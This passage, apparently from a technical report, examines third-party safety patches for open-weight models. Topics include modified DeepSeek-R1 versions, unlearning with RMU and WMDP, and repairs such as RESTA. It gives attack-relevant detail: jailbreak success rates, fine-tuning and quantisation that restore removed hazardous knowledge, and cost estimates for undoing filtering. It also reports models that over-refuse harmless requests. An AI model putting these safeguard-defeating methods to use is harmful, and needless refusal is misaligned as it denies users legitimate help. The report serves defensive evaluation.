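| Cybercrime | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Copyright | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

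Microsoft's training cut harmful answers by more than half, a real improvement for a model of this size. But the published rates imply that just over half of the reduction came from requests for copyrighted text, which have little to do with danger and made up about 80 of the 320 harmful requests. The model still helped with 38.5% of the cybercrime requests, the category that causes the most concern as open models become more capable.

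The results for R1 1776 suggest that removing censorship from a model can have side effects. Perplexity's version fulfilled about 13 more of the 320 harmful requests than the original did, too few to prove that removing the censorship weakened other refusals. The evidence that the model got worse at mathematics in Chinese is stronger. Perplexity had not reported this loss, which another company found in its own tests.

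Microsoft's own tests have gaps too. Its tables include no test like XSTest, so a deployer can't tell whether MAI-DS-R1 refuses too many harmless requests, as RealSafe-R1 does. They also include no jailbreak methods such as PAIR. Microsoft warns that the model keeps R1's earlier limitations, "including security considerations". The company also did not plan to maintain the model like a software product. Microsoft (2025) stated in a later data summary that it was not collecting new data to update it. By then the hosted version was also becoming unavailable, as OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* (2025) lists no provider after 12 December.

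### Two models called DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. Reuters reported that Huawei had used 1,000 of its Ascend chips to train it, and that DeepSeek had no apparent involvement. The project's guide, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes Chinese and English training examples based on domestic and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example pairs a safe answer with a chain of thought that explains it. The developers trained R1 on such examples, then used reinforcement learning.

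Huawei said its "safe" DeepSeek model was nearly 100% successful at blocking common harmful content, which it said included toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive material. Jackson (2025) reports 14 threat types in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*. When testers disguised requests with role play or coded text, success fell to 40%. The overall score was 83%, which Huawei described as 8 to 15% better than the original R1 and a large Qwen model. If those are percentage points, the original already scored around 70%, and the training added much less than the near-perfect figure suggests. Huawei also reported that the model lost less than 1% of its general ability.

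A deployer outside China would want to know how much better the model became at refusing, for example, to help with a violent crime, but the headline rate can't show this because it combines political content with everything else.

China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, had used the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe six months earlier for a different model. Its researchers trained the full R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and ordinary reasoning. They tested the resulting models on a Chinese benchmark that covers discrimination, commercial violations and "violation of values", among other things. On average, the models' accuracy at recognising risky content rose from 74% to 84%, and the share of risky questions they refused rose from 61% to 69%. The share of harmful answers fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. Their programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

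The full R1 made its largest gain, 72 points, at recognising content that incites separatism. Because the models share a name, a deployer who searches for DeepSeek-R1-Safe could easily end up with the wrong one.

### Opposite changes to political speech

Microsoft and Huawei both modified DeepSeek's R1, with opposite effects on how it handles political topics. Microsoft's version answers 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, and its model page says the training improved R1's "responsiveness on blocked topics and its risk profile". Huawei says its version, which has "Safe" in its name, blocks politically sensitive content nearly every time.

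Both companies wanted a model that refuses to help with crimes, and both say they achieved this with almost no loss of general ability. Microsoft also distinguished political openness from harmful answers more carefully than the comparison may suggest, since it measured the two separately. But it released both changes in a single model, MAI-DS-R1, so a deployer can't use it to get fewer harmful answers without also changing how its model discusses Taiwan.

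Each version suits the law and customs of a different place. Reuters explains that Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, so a company in Shanghai might see Huawei's refusals as a requirement for doing business. Microsoft warns that its version may produce political content that conflicts with local law. In most other countries, refusing to discuss Chinese politics makes a chatbot worse, and repeating official positions as fact may mislead users. A third party that calls its patch a safety patch takes a side in disputes over what a model should say, whether or not it has the right to do so.

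Ordinary tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge would not reveal any of this, because their scores are nearly the same before and after either change. A deployer learns what a patch does to political speech only if the maker reports it or the deployer asks the model political questions. At a minimum, makers should publish a separate score for each kind of refusal they add or remove, rather than a single "safety" percentage. Microsoft's tables come fairly close to this.

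### The cost of switching to a replacement checkpoint

Apart from the datasets, these makers published replacement checkpoints. Perplexity and Microsoft stored theirs at 16 bits per weight, so the download for the full model is

$$671 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.34 \text{ terabytes}$$

Downloading Zhejiang University and Huawei's safety version of the full R1 takes about three hours at one gigabit per second, and a 7-billion-weight model such as *RealSafe-R1-7B* takes a couple of minutes. Neither download is much of an obstacle, since anyone with the hardware to run the full R1 can afford the disk space. The hardware itself can be an obstacle. Zhejiang University and Huawei's instructions call for at least eight of Huawei's Atlas servers, and a deployer with Nvidia processors would have to adapt the software first.

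Testing a replacement model takes more work than downloading it. Training that adjusts all of a model's weights, as China Unicom's did, can change any behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to safety. A Chinese tutoring company that had switched to R1 1776 relying on Perplexity's report would have got a model that was worse at school mathematics, and would have found this out only by testing the model itself. The company would also have had to redo any fine-tuning on the replacement and check that this had not undone the new refusals.

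All of these releases date from 2025 and are versions of R1, which newer models have long since overtaken. A search of research preprints from January 2026 onwards found no third-party safety versions of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2, GLM-5 or Qwen3.5. The search did not cover model hubs, company announcements or the press, where such releases would be most likely to appear, so some may well exist. The closest match in the research literature is Han and Takahashi's set of rank-1 adapters for variants of Qwen3.5-27B. Unlike the R1 versions, these adapters are patches in the strict sense.

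## Patches that remove dangerous knowledge

The safety versions of DeepSeek-R1 changed which requests the model would answer, but their makers did not set out to change what it knew. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that someone who gets past the refusals gains nothing useful.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it has lost knowledge or merely stopped producing it. Researchers test this by training the model a little further. If eight examples restore a whole skill, most of it must still have been in the weights, because eight examples are too few to teach it. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training or editing that a safeguard survives, and most unlearning patches have very little.

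### How representation misdirection works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that researchers still use as a standard of comparison. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict what comes next. RMU trains the model to produce junk activations for hazardous text and its usual activations for everything else.

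The maker needs a hazardous set of texts, $D_f$, and an ordinary set, $D_r$. Li, Pan and colleagues used biology papers and passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code, as hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as ordinary text. They also picked a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length 1, and kept it fixed throughout training. The loss for hazardous text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

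where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model in training. This loss is lowest when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The number $c$ sets the vector's length. Li, Pan and colleagues found that unusually long activations in the earlier layers are hard for later layers to process.

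A second loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $M_{\text{old}}$, on ordinary text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects ordinary knowledge. It changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, so the delta is zero in all other layers and the patch stays small. The maker also needs nothing from the developer except the published weights, which makes RMU look ideal for a third party.

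### The WMDP test and the first results

Li, Pan and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to measure how much a model had unlearned. It is a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The dataset cost over $200,000 to develop and has 3,668 questions in the final version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so these cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a component of it. WMDP seems a reasonable stand-in for that knowledge, because models scored about the same on the public biology questions as on 122 that the researchers had held back as too sensitive, both before and after unlearning.

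Random guessing scores 25% on the biology questions, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A middling score may therefore reflect test-taking tricks more than knowledge.

These are the original results for RMU, with general knowledge measured by MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects:

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
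|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Li, Pan and colleagues didn't apply RMU to chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

They also tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. On two sample prompts, the GCG jailbreak overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. These results were encouraging for the researchers' main intended setting, where a provider hosts the model and applies unlearning before offering it to users, but someone who has the weights can do much more to recover the knowledge.

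### How long the removal lasts

Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives training on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues looked at independent tests and concluded that the best defences resisted tampering for only several hundred training steps. A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. Many methods failed within dozens of steps, and those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

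Recent measurements of RMU show the same weakness. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), Zephyr-7B scored 44.6% on the cybersecurity questions before RMU, 27.0% after it and 42.4% after further training. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, with what the researchers considered a modest amount of further training. It regained 30 points when a refined version of RMU was used.

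Some methods look far more durable, but only because they damage the whole model. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that after gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B scored about 25% on the cybersecurity questions however it was tested, but it also scored about 25% on MMLU, so it was guessing on both. In the TRIAGE tests, too, the models that regained little had already collapsed. However, a related method, GradDiff, cut Qwen2.5-14B's cybersecurity score from 58% to 25%, and further training restored only three points. Its MMLU score fell from 79% to 73%, then to 69% after the further training. This result covers only one model and one kind of further training, but it suggests that a removal can last without ruining the rest of the model.

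RMU's early success against probes and jailbreaks also looks less impressive now. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, describes tests in which Łucki and colleagues, without changing any weights, restored an unlearned model's biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They concluded that current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does.

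The study closest to a third party's situation comes from the company Reflection. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) looked for a change that someone could make to a finished model after a test had flagged a dangerous skill. The change had to remove the skill, withstand further training and leave related skills intact. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as the ability to program in Perl. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

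Proud and Fram applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a single layer of Qwen3-8B. All five runs removed about half or more of the model's Perl ability without exceeding the limits set for damage to Python, Bash (a language for giving commands to a computer) or general text. But after training on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of the Perl ability they had lost. Editing more layers made the removal hard to control. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. At each setting that edited more than one layer, at most two of the five runs reached the target without failing another check. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone is not enough to show that an open-weight model is safe.

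Researchers keep proposing sturdier methods. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), after retraining on 60 hazardous samples, a model unlearned with NPO answered 63% of the biology questions correctly, while one with an added protection called BECON answered 36% correctly. The improvement is large, but it was reported by the method's own inventors, and retraining on 60 samples is a small attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which also proposes a sturdier method, warns that practitioners may put too much trust in unlearning as a complete guarantee.

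### Filtering the data before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering hazardous text out of the training data, the approach OpenAI took with gpt-oss. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, to compare filtered with unfiltered data. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strict version discarded all the flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier that determined which to discard. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

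The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on biology text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods in the comparison withstood. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers tested it on gpt-oss.

A third party could offer its own model trained on filtered data, or press the developer to filter the data for its next model, but neither would fix the copies people already run. A stronger method has the same limit because it also works during pretraining, the long first stage of training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also used gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. Its one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering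 alone to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers.

Even filtering takes little computing to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Obtaining the text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues think it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, since even the relatively harmless WMDP data were expensive to assemble.

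Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran the same kind of experiment on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others. The harm to viral predictions grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral mutations.

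Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The missing sequences were also mostly public, which made them easier for an attacker to restore than secret or scattered information would be. AISI called the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found rapid recovery in some cases, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

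A model that lacks dangerous knowledge is not necessarily resistant to tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs mathematical examples in which a model contains no information about a dataset yet acquires what was missing in a single training step. How quickly a model relearns depends on how its weights respond to training, so a patch maker has to measure relearning directly. Even if a patch removed knowledge as thoroughly as filtering does, an attacker with the right data might need only an afternoon or two of rented computing time to restore it.

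### When the model can look the answer up

Filtered models can still answer questions about the missing knowledge when given a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues tested such models on 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the models answered well when they also had the abstract of a relevant paper.

Third parties may have an advantage here, because circuit breaking, which works on finished models, did better than filtering. It trains LoRA adapters to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them on harmless text, and a third party could distribute these adapters as a patch. Models with this protection resisted answering even when given the abstract, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied document.

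The harm from this gap may be limited, because someone who has found the right document can often read it without help. A model that searches the web for its user could do more harm, especially if the user doesn't know what to look for. Human experts search more effectively than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. If so, removing knowledge from a model would also make it worse at finding that knowledge. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

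### Where useful and dangerous skills overlap

RMU damaged harmless knowledge even in its first tests. Li, Pan and colleagues found that the model retained college-level biology and computer science, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The ordinary text they used to preserve the model's other knowledge came from Wikipedia, so it included few examples of harmless virology. They had also collected ordinary texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them, because text too similar to the hazardous set retaught the model what it was supposed to forget.

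Averages over many subjects hide most of this damage. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore tested models on safe, expert-level questions that are close in subject to the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 such questions on biology and 100 on cybersecurity. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The results for RMU were:

| Model and subject | Hazardous questions, before and after | After, with the best jailbreak | Safe neighbouring questions, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
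|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 65.9% → 31.7% | 36.4% | 98% → 47% | 58.7% → 57.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 41.8% → 30.4% | 31.8% | 96% → 46% | 58.7% → 57.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 69.1% → 25.0% | 28.1% | 100% → 26% | 60.1% → 40.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | 44.4% → 26.6% | 26.6% | 97% → 25% | 60.1% → 23.0% |

Zephyr-7B lost only one point on MMLU but more than half of its score on the safe questions on neighbouring topics. Llama-3-8B did worse, scoring at chance on every test in the table after cybersecurity unlearning. Its near-perfect resistance to jailbreaks therefore reflects a general loss of ability.

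The overlap is worst in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Fixing a browser flaw, for example, requires understanding how an attacker could exploit it. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledged that unlearning might hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggested that a provider could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as security professionals. With open weights, attackers can get the original too, so a security team that installs the patch may weaken its own model without hindering them.

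Protecting a neighbouring skill is difficult even when the patch's maker knows which one is at risk. When Proud and Fram tried to remove Perl from all layers and stop at the right moment, three of five runs exceeded the limit for damage to Bash before reaching the target for Perl. They then added Bash to the text the training was supposed to preserve, but all five new runs still exceeded the Bash limit before reaching the target.

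### Who can still use a patch that is easy to undo

A patch can be useful even if a few hundred training steps can reverse it. It won't stop a determined misuser, but neither would an irreversible patch, because such a person would never install one. Tamper resistance is much more valuable when a developer adds it before release, while no unprotected copy is in circulation.

A deployer that wants the knowledge removed, such as a company running a tutoring chatbot for schools, mainly needs to know how much a pupil can extract through prompts. For Zephyr-7B with RMU, the most successful of Diamant and colleagues' jailbreaks raised the biology score only from 31.7% to 36.4%, still far below the original 65.9%. Other methods were less dependable. On Llama-3-8B, simNPO lowered the biology score to 26%, about as low as RMU did, but a jailbreak raised it to 60%. The company should therefore ask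 for a patch's results under jailbreaks as well as on direct questions.

A patched model may still reveal some of the knowledge the patch was meant to remove. In Proud and Fram's geography tests, the most deeply edited RMU models often failed to rank the correct completion of a sentence first. But when the researchers offered several candidate answers and compared the probability of a "yes" for each, the correct answer always had the highest probability. Most chatbots don't show users these probabilities, but someone with a shortlist of guesses might learn something by asking about each one.

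The deployer can also undo the patch by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) also lists harmless fine-tuning among the ways supposedly removed behaviour can return, and compressing a model can have the same effect. A deployer that plans to fine-tune should do so before applying the patch, and repeat the tests after any later change.

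Losing some specialist virology matters little to the tutoring company. A hospital laboratory or a security firm would probably find the same patch unacceptable, because it could remove the knowledge they installed the model for.

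## Applying a patch to modified and compressed copies

Programmers write a software patch for a known version of a program, and the installer can check the version before changing anything. Open-weight models rarely stay in one version. Many people run derivatives, which are models made from another model by fine-tuning, merging or compression. Casper and colleagues point out that an open model has often gone through many stages of modification and redistribution in several countries. A patch maker can test the developer's original and some popular public derivatives, but not a model that a bank has fine-tuned on its own records and keeps on its own servers, even though the bank may also want the patch.

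### How two changes interact

If $W$ is the original weights, $U$ the user's change and $P$ the patch, the patched copy's weights are $W + U + P$. This addition is possible whenever the matrices have the same shape, but the patched copy may not behave as the maker's tests of $W + P$ suggest.

Let $L$ be an error that counts both missed refusals and needless ones. If both changes are small, a second-order expansion gives

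$$L(W+U+P) \approx L(W) + \left[g^\top U + \tfrac{1}{2}U^\top H U\right] + \left[g^\top P + \tfrac{1}{2}P^\top H P\right] + U^\top H P$$

where $g$ is the slope of the error at $W$, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the slope for one weight changes when another weight moves. The first bracket is the effect of the user's change alone, and the second is the effect of the patch alone. The last term, $U^\top H P$, is the cross term. The patch's effect on the fine-tuned copy is therefore its effect on the original plus the cross term. If the cross term is close to zero, the patch works about as well as it did in the maker's tests. A positive cross term makes it less useful, or even harmful.

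Suppose a model has a single weight, $w = 0$, and its error is $L = (w-1)^2$. A patch that adds 0.5 to the weight lowers the error from 1 to 0.25. If fine-tuning has moved the weight to $-0.5$, the same patch lowers the error more, from 2.25 to 1. But if fine-tuning has moved the weight to 1, the patch overshoots and raises the error from 0 to 0.25. Something similar can happen when a deployer adds a refusal patch to a model that already refuses too much.

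The same formula applies if $L$ measures the user's own task, such as summarising bank records. A maker who doesn't have $U$ can't calculate the cross term, and the expansion becomes unreliable for large changes. Makers can only learn the patch's effect by applying it to fine-tuned models and testing them.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, so two companies can fine-tune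 on the same data and end up with models that need different amounts of repair.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, showed that simple addition can repair much of this damage. Their method, RESTA, starts by training the original model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers until it loses its refusals. Subtracting the weights of this unsafe model from the original gives a safety vector:

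$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = W - W_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad W_{\text{repaired}} = W + U + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues set the strength $\gamma$ to 0.5 and tested the method on copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, programming or mathematics. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in copies fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in copies where fine-tuning had changed all the weights. The LoRA copies lost on average 2.4% of their task scores, and the fully fine-tuned copies lost 0.5%. They did not test whether the vector would work on a different model.

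RESTA can make a model worse when there is little to repair. When Zhao and colleagues applied a version of it to the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused rose from 8% to 66%. The average jailbreak success rate also rose, from 21% to 35.5%. A deployer should therefore measure how much safety its copy has lost before applying a patch.

Deliberate damage is harder to undo. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful examples, then tried to repair the resulting copies. RESTA raised the share of safe answers from 18% to 99% in the copy trained on 100 examples, but only from 10% to 15% in a copy trained on a different set of 500. Applying RESTA more strongly raised the second copy's share to 74%, but the same strength cut the score of a harmless user's summarisation model from 50% to 6%. Methods that remove suspicious parts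 of the user's change had a similar problem. One of them, SafeDelta, brought the share of safe answers to 98% in a copy trained on both mathematics and harmful examples, but cut its mathematics test score from 40% to 2%.

Li and colleagues' own adapter did much better, probably because they had trained it on a series of increasingly damaged models. It made at least 94% of answers safe in all twelve combinations of two base models and six harmful or mixed training sets, and changed task scores by no more than 1.7 points. When they used this adapter instead of the safety vector in RESTA's formula, at one strength 98% of the harmful copy's answers were safe and the harmless copy scored 46% on summarisation, so the choice of patch mattered more than the formula. They left borderline requests to future work, so it is unclear how often the patched models refuse harmless questions.

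RESTA's designers and Li and colleagues fine-tuned their own models, whereas Han and Takahashi tested repairs on public derivatives made with many different methods. On the eight variants of Llama-3.2-1B, RESTA raised the average safety score by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for Han and Takahashi's own rank-1 patch. Both repairs left the variants slightly safer on average than the original model. RESTA did better on harmless requests, so both methods raised the average of all four scores by 2.3 points. Han and Takahashi also compared each variant's refusal direction with the original's to see whether they could predict which variants the patch would help. The directions ranged from nearly identical to almost unrelated, but their similarity did not predict the gain.

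Several other papers propose repairs. *LSSF* (2026) adds only the low-rank part of a safety vector. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) copies the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights, much as Han and Takahashi do. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged, on the grounds that editing them may make the model worse at what the user trained it to do.

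### New versions, different bases and merged models

When a developer releases a new version of a model, an old patch may still work. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports adding the difference in weights between the raw and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.0 to the raw Llama 3.1, and also transferring the difference from 3.1 back to 3.0. With no further training, the resulting model often performed about as well as the official instruction-trained model of the same version. Transfer to an older version is useful for patching because some deployers stay on old releases for years. But the main comparison tested mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following. Refusals may carry over in the same way, but a patch maker would have to check.

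Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are closely related. A patch made for one model usually won't fit a model with a different architecture, because the matrices have different shapes or the models have different numbers of layers. In that case, the software will at least report an error.

A different base model with the same architecture is more dangerous, because the patch loads normally and then changes the wrong weights. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Take two consecutive matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, with a function between them that acts on each unit separately. If $\Pi$ is a matrix that shuffles the units, then replacing $W_1$ with $\Pi W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2\Pi^\top$ leaves the model's output exactly the same. But a patch $P_1$ for the first matrix must then become $\Pi P_1$. Two separately trained models can differ by a shuffle like this and in many other ways.

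*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a way to match the units of two model versions before transferring a change between them. If the models have different numbers of layers, it suggests removing layers from the larger one or repeating the last block of the smaller one. It also warns that people must check the transferred changes for new errors and biases. So far, the method suits a laboratory making a new patch better than a deployer installing an old one.

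A model's name does not reliably indicate which patch fits it. For example, a delta for the full R1 does not fit any of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, because those are based on Qwen and Llama.

Merged models can cause trouble even when the base is right. If someone averages two fine-tuned copies of the same original, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W + U_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(W + U_2) = W + \tfrac{1}{2}(U_1 + U_2)$$

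Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies of $W$ produces another fine-tuned copy, and a patch for $W$ may well work on it. But if one parent already contained the patch, the merged model contains half of it, and installing it again applies one and a half times the intended change. A deployer would need to know the ancestry of both parents to notice.

### Rounding to four bits

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks Llama-2-7B from 13 gigabytes to a little over 3, which fits on many home computers. But rounding the weights in this way can erase a patch that changes them only slightly.

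Suppose the weights in a group lie between $-0.08$ and $0.08$. Four bits can encode 16 levels, and the distance between neighbouring levels is

$$\frac{0.08-(-0.08)}{15} \approx 0.0107$$

The software rounds each weight to the nearest level it can store. If a patch moves a weight by 0.002, the stored value changes only when the weight crosses the midpoint between two levels. If the levels are 0.0107 apart and the weights are spread evenly between them, this happens in $0.002/0.0107 \approx 19\%$ of cases. With 8 bits, there are 256 levels about 0.0006 apart, so a move of 0.002 always changes the stored value.

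Rounding to 4 bits leaves 81% of the weights unchanged by the patch but preserves the patch's average change. Each of the other 19% crosses a midpoint and jumps by the full 0.0107, more than five times as far as the patch moved it, so the average change is still $0.19 \times 0.0107 \approx 0.002$. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, explain that this is why small changes spread over many weights should normally survive. In a row of 4,096 weights that all push the output the same way, the total change would be about 30 times as large as the random error from rounding, if the errors are independent.

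A deployer has to patch the 16-bit weights before compressing them, or run the patch as a separate adapter beside the compressed weights. In a compressed file, every weight is already exactly on a level, so adding 0.002 to each and rounding to the same levels again returns every weight to its old value and removes the patch. OpenAI's file for gpt-oss-120b already averages about 4.5 bits per weight, so an adapter is probably more practical for that model.

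### When unlearned text comes back

Unlearning patches have sometimes failed badly under 4-bit rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then made to forget them. For methods that also tried to preserve other knowledge, the models retained on average 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The following scores measure how closely a model's continuation of a Harry Potter passage matched the real text:

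| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without them | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent and ordinary text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Unlearned with NPO and ordinary text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Two more careful compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave similar results on the news articles. Zhang and colleagues explained the results by arguing that unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned weights round to nearly the same values.

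Yuan and Yuan found a more specific cause for much of the problem. Many unlearning programs store weights during training in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near 0.05, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, while a typical unlearning step is about 0.00001. The program rounds each step away, so a weight of that size stays the same even after a thousand steps. In the two most widely used toolkits, this rounding left 83% to 95% of the weights unchanged. Only weights smaller than about 0.004 can change, because bf16 numbers are closer together near zero. Some 4-bit formats then store nearly all of these tiny weights as the same few values, which erases the unlearning.

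Their remedy was to round up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve small steps on average. In Llama-2-7B trained on the news articles, this cut the score for recalling text after 4-bit compression from 30.2 to 0.09. Training had removed too much from those models, so Yuan and Yuan also compared versions they had stopped training earlier. In these, compression raised the recall score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 with random rounding. With one unlearning method and the usual settings, however, random rounding also made Qwen2.5-1.5B lose most of the knowledge it was supposed to keep, so the maker has to retune the training.

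Other remedies give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used larger training steps on only the most relevant parts of the model. In the Harry Potter test, this cut NPO's 4-bit score from 66 to zero, but the gradient-ascent version lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a score of 5.8 for recalling the news articles after 4-bit compression, compared with 20.1 for a model never trained on them. The unlearned model's score on questions about the articles rose by 9.4 points with compression, but stayed below that of the model never trained on them.

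These tests mostly concern memorised text, and the results for dangerous knowledge are less alarming. After Yuan and Yuan trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, it scored 34.0% on the hazardous questions before 4-bit compression with ordinary rounding and 33.4% after it. *KUDA* (2026) also reports that its unlearning remained effective on WMDP at both 8 and 4 bits, although the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. But compression can also weaken refusal patches, as Yuan and Yuan found after training Qwen2.5 to refuse harmful requests.

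The problem can also look different in newer models. In Qwen3.8-27B, where the unlearning changed only four layers, ordinary rounding mostly prevented it from working in the first place. The tests did not cover models with 70 billion or more weights, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. A maker has to run its own tests on the largest open models.

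### What a patch maker should publish

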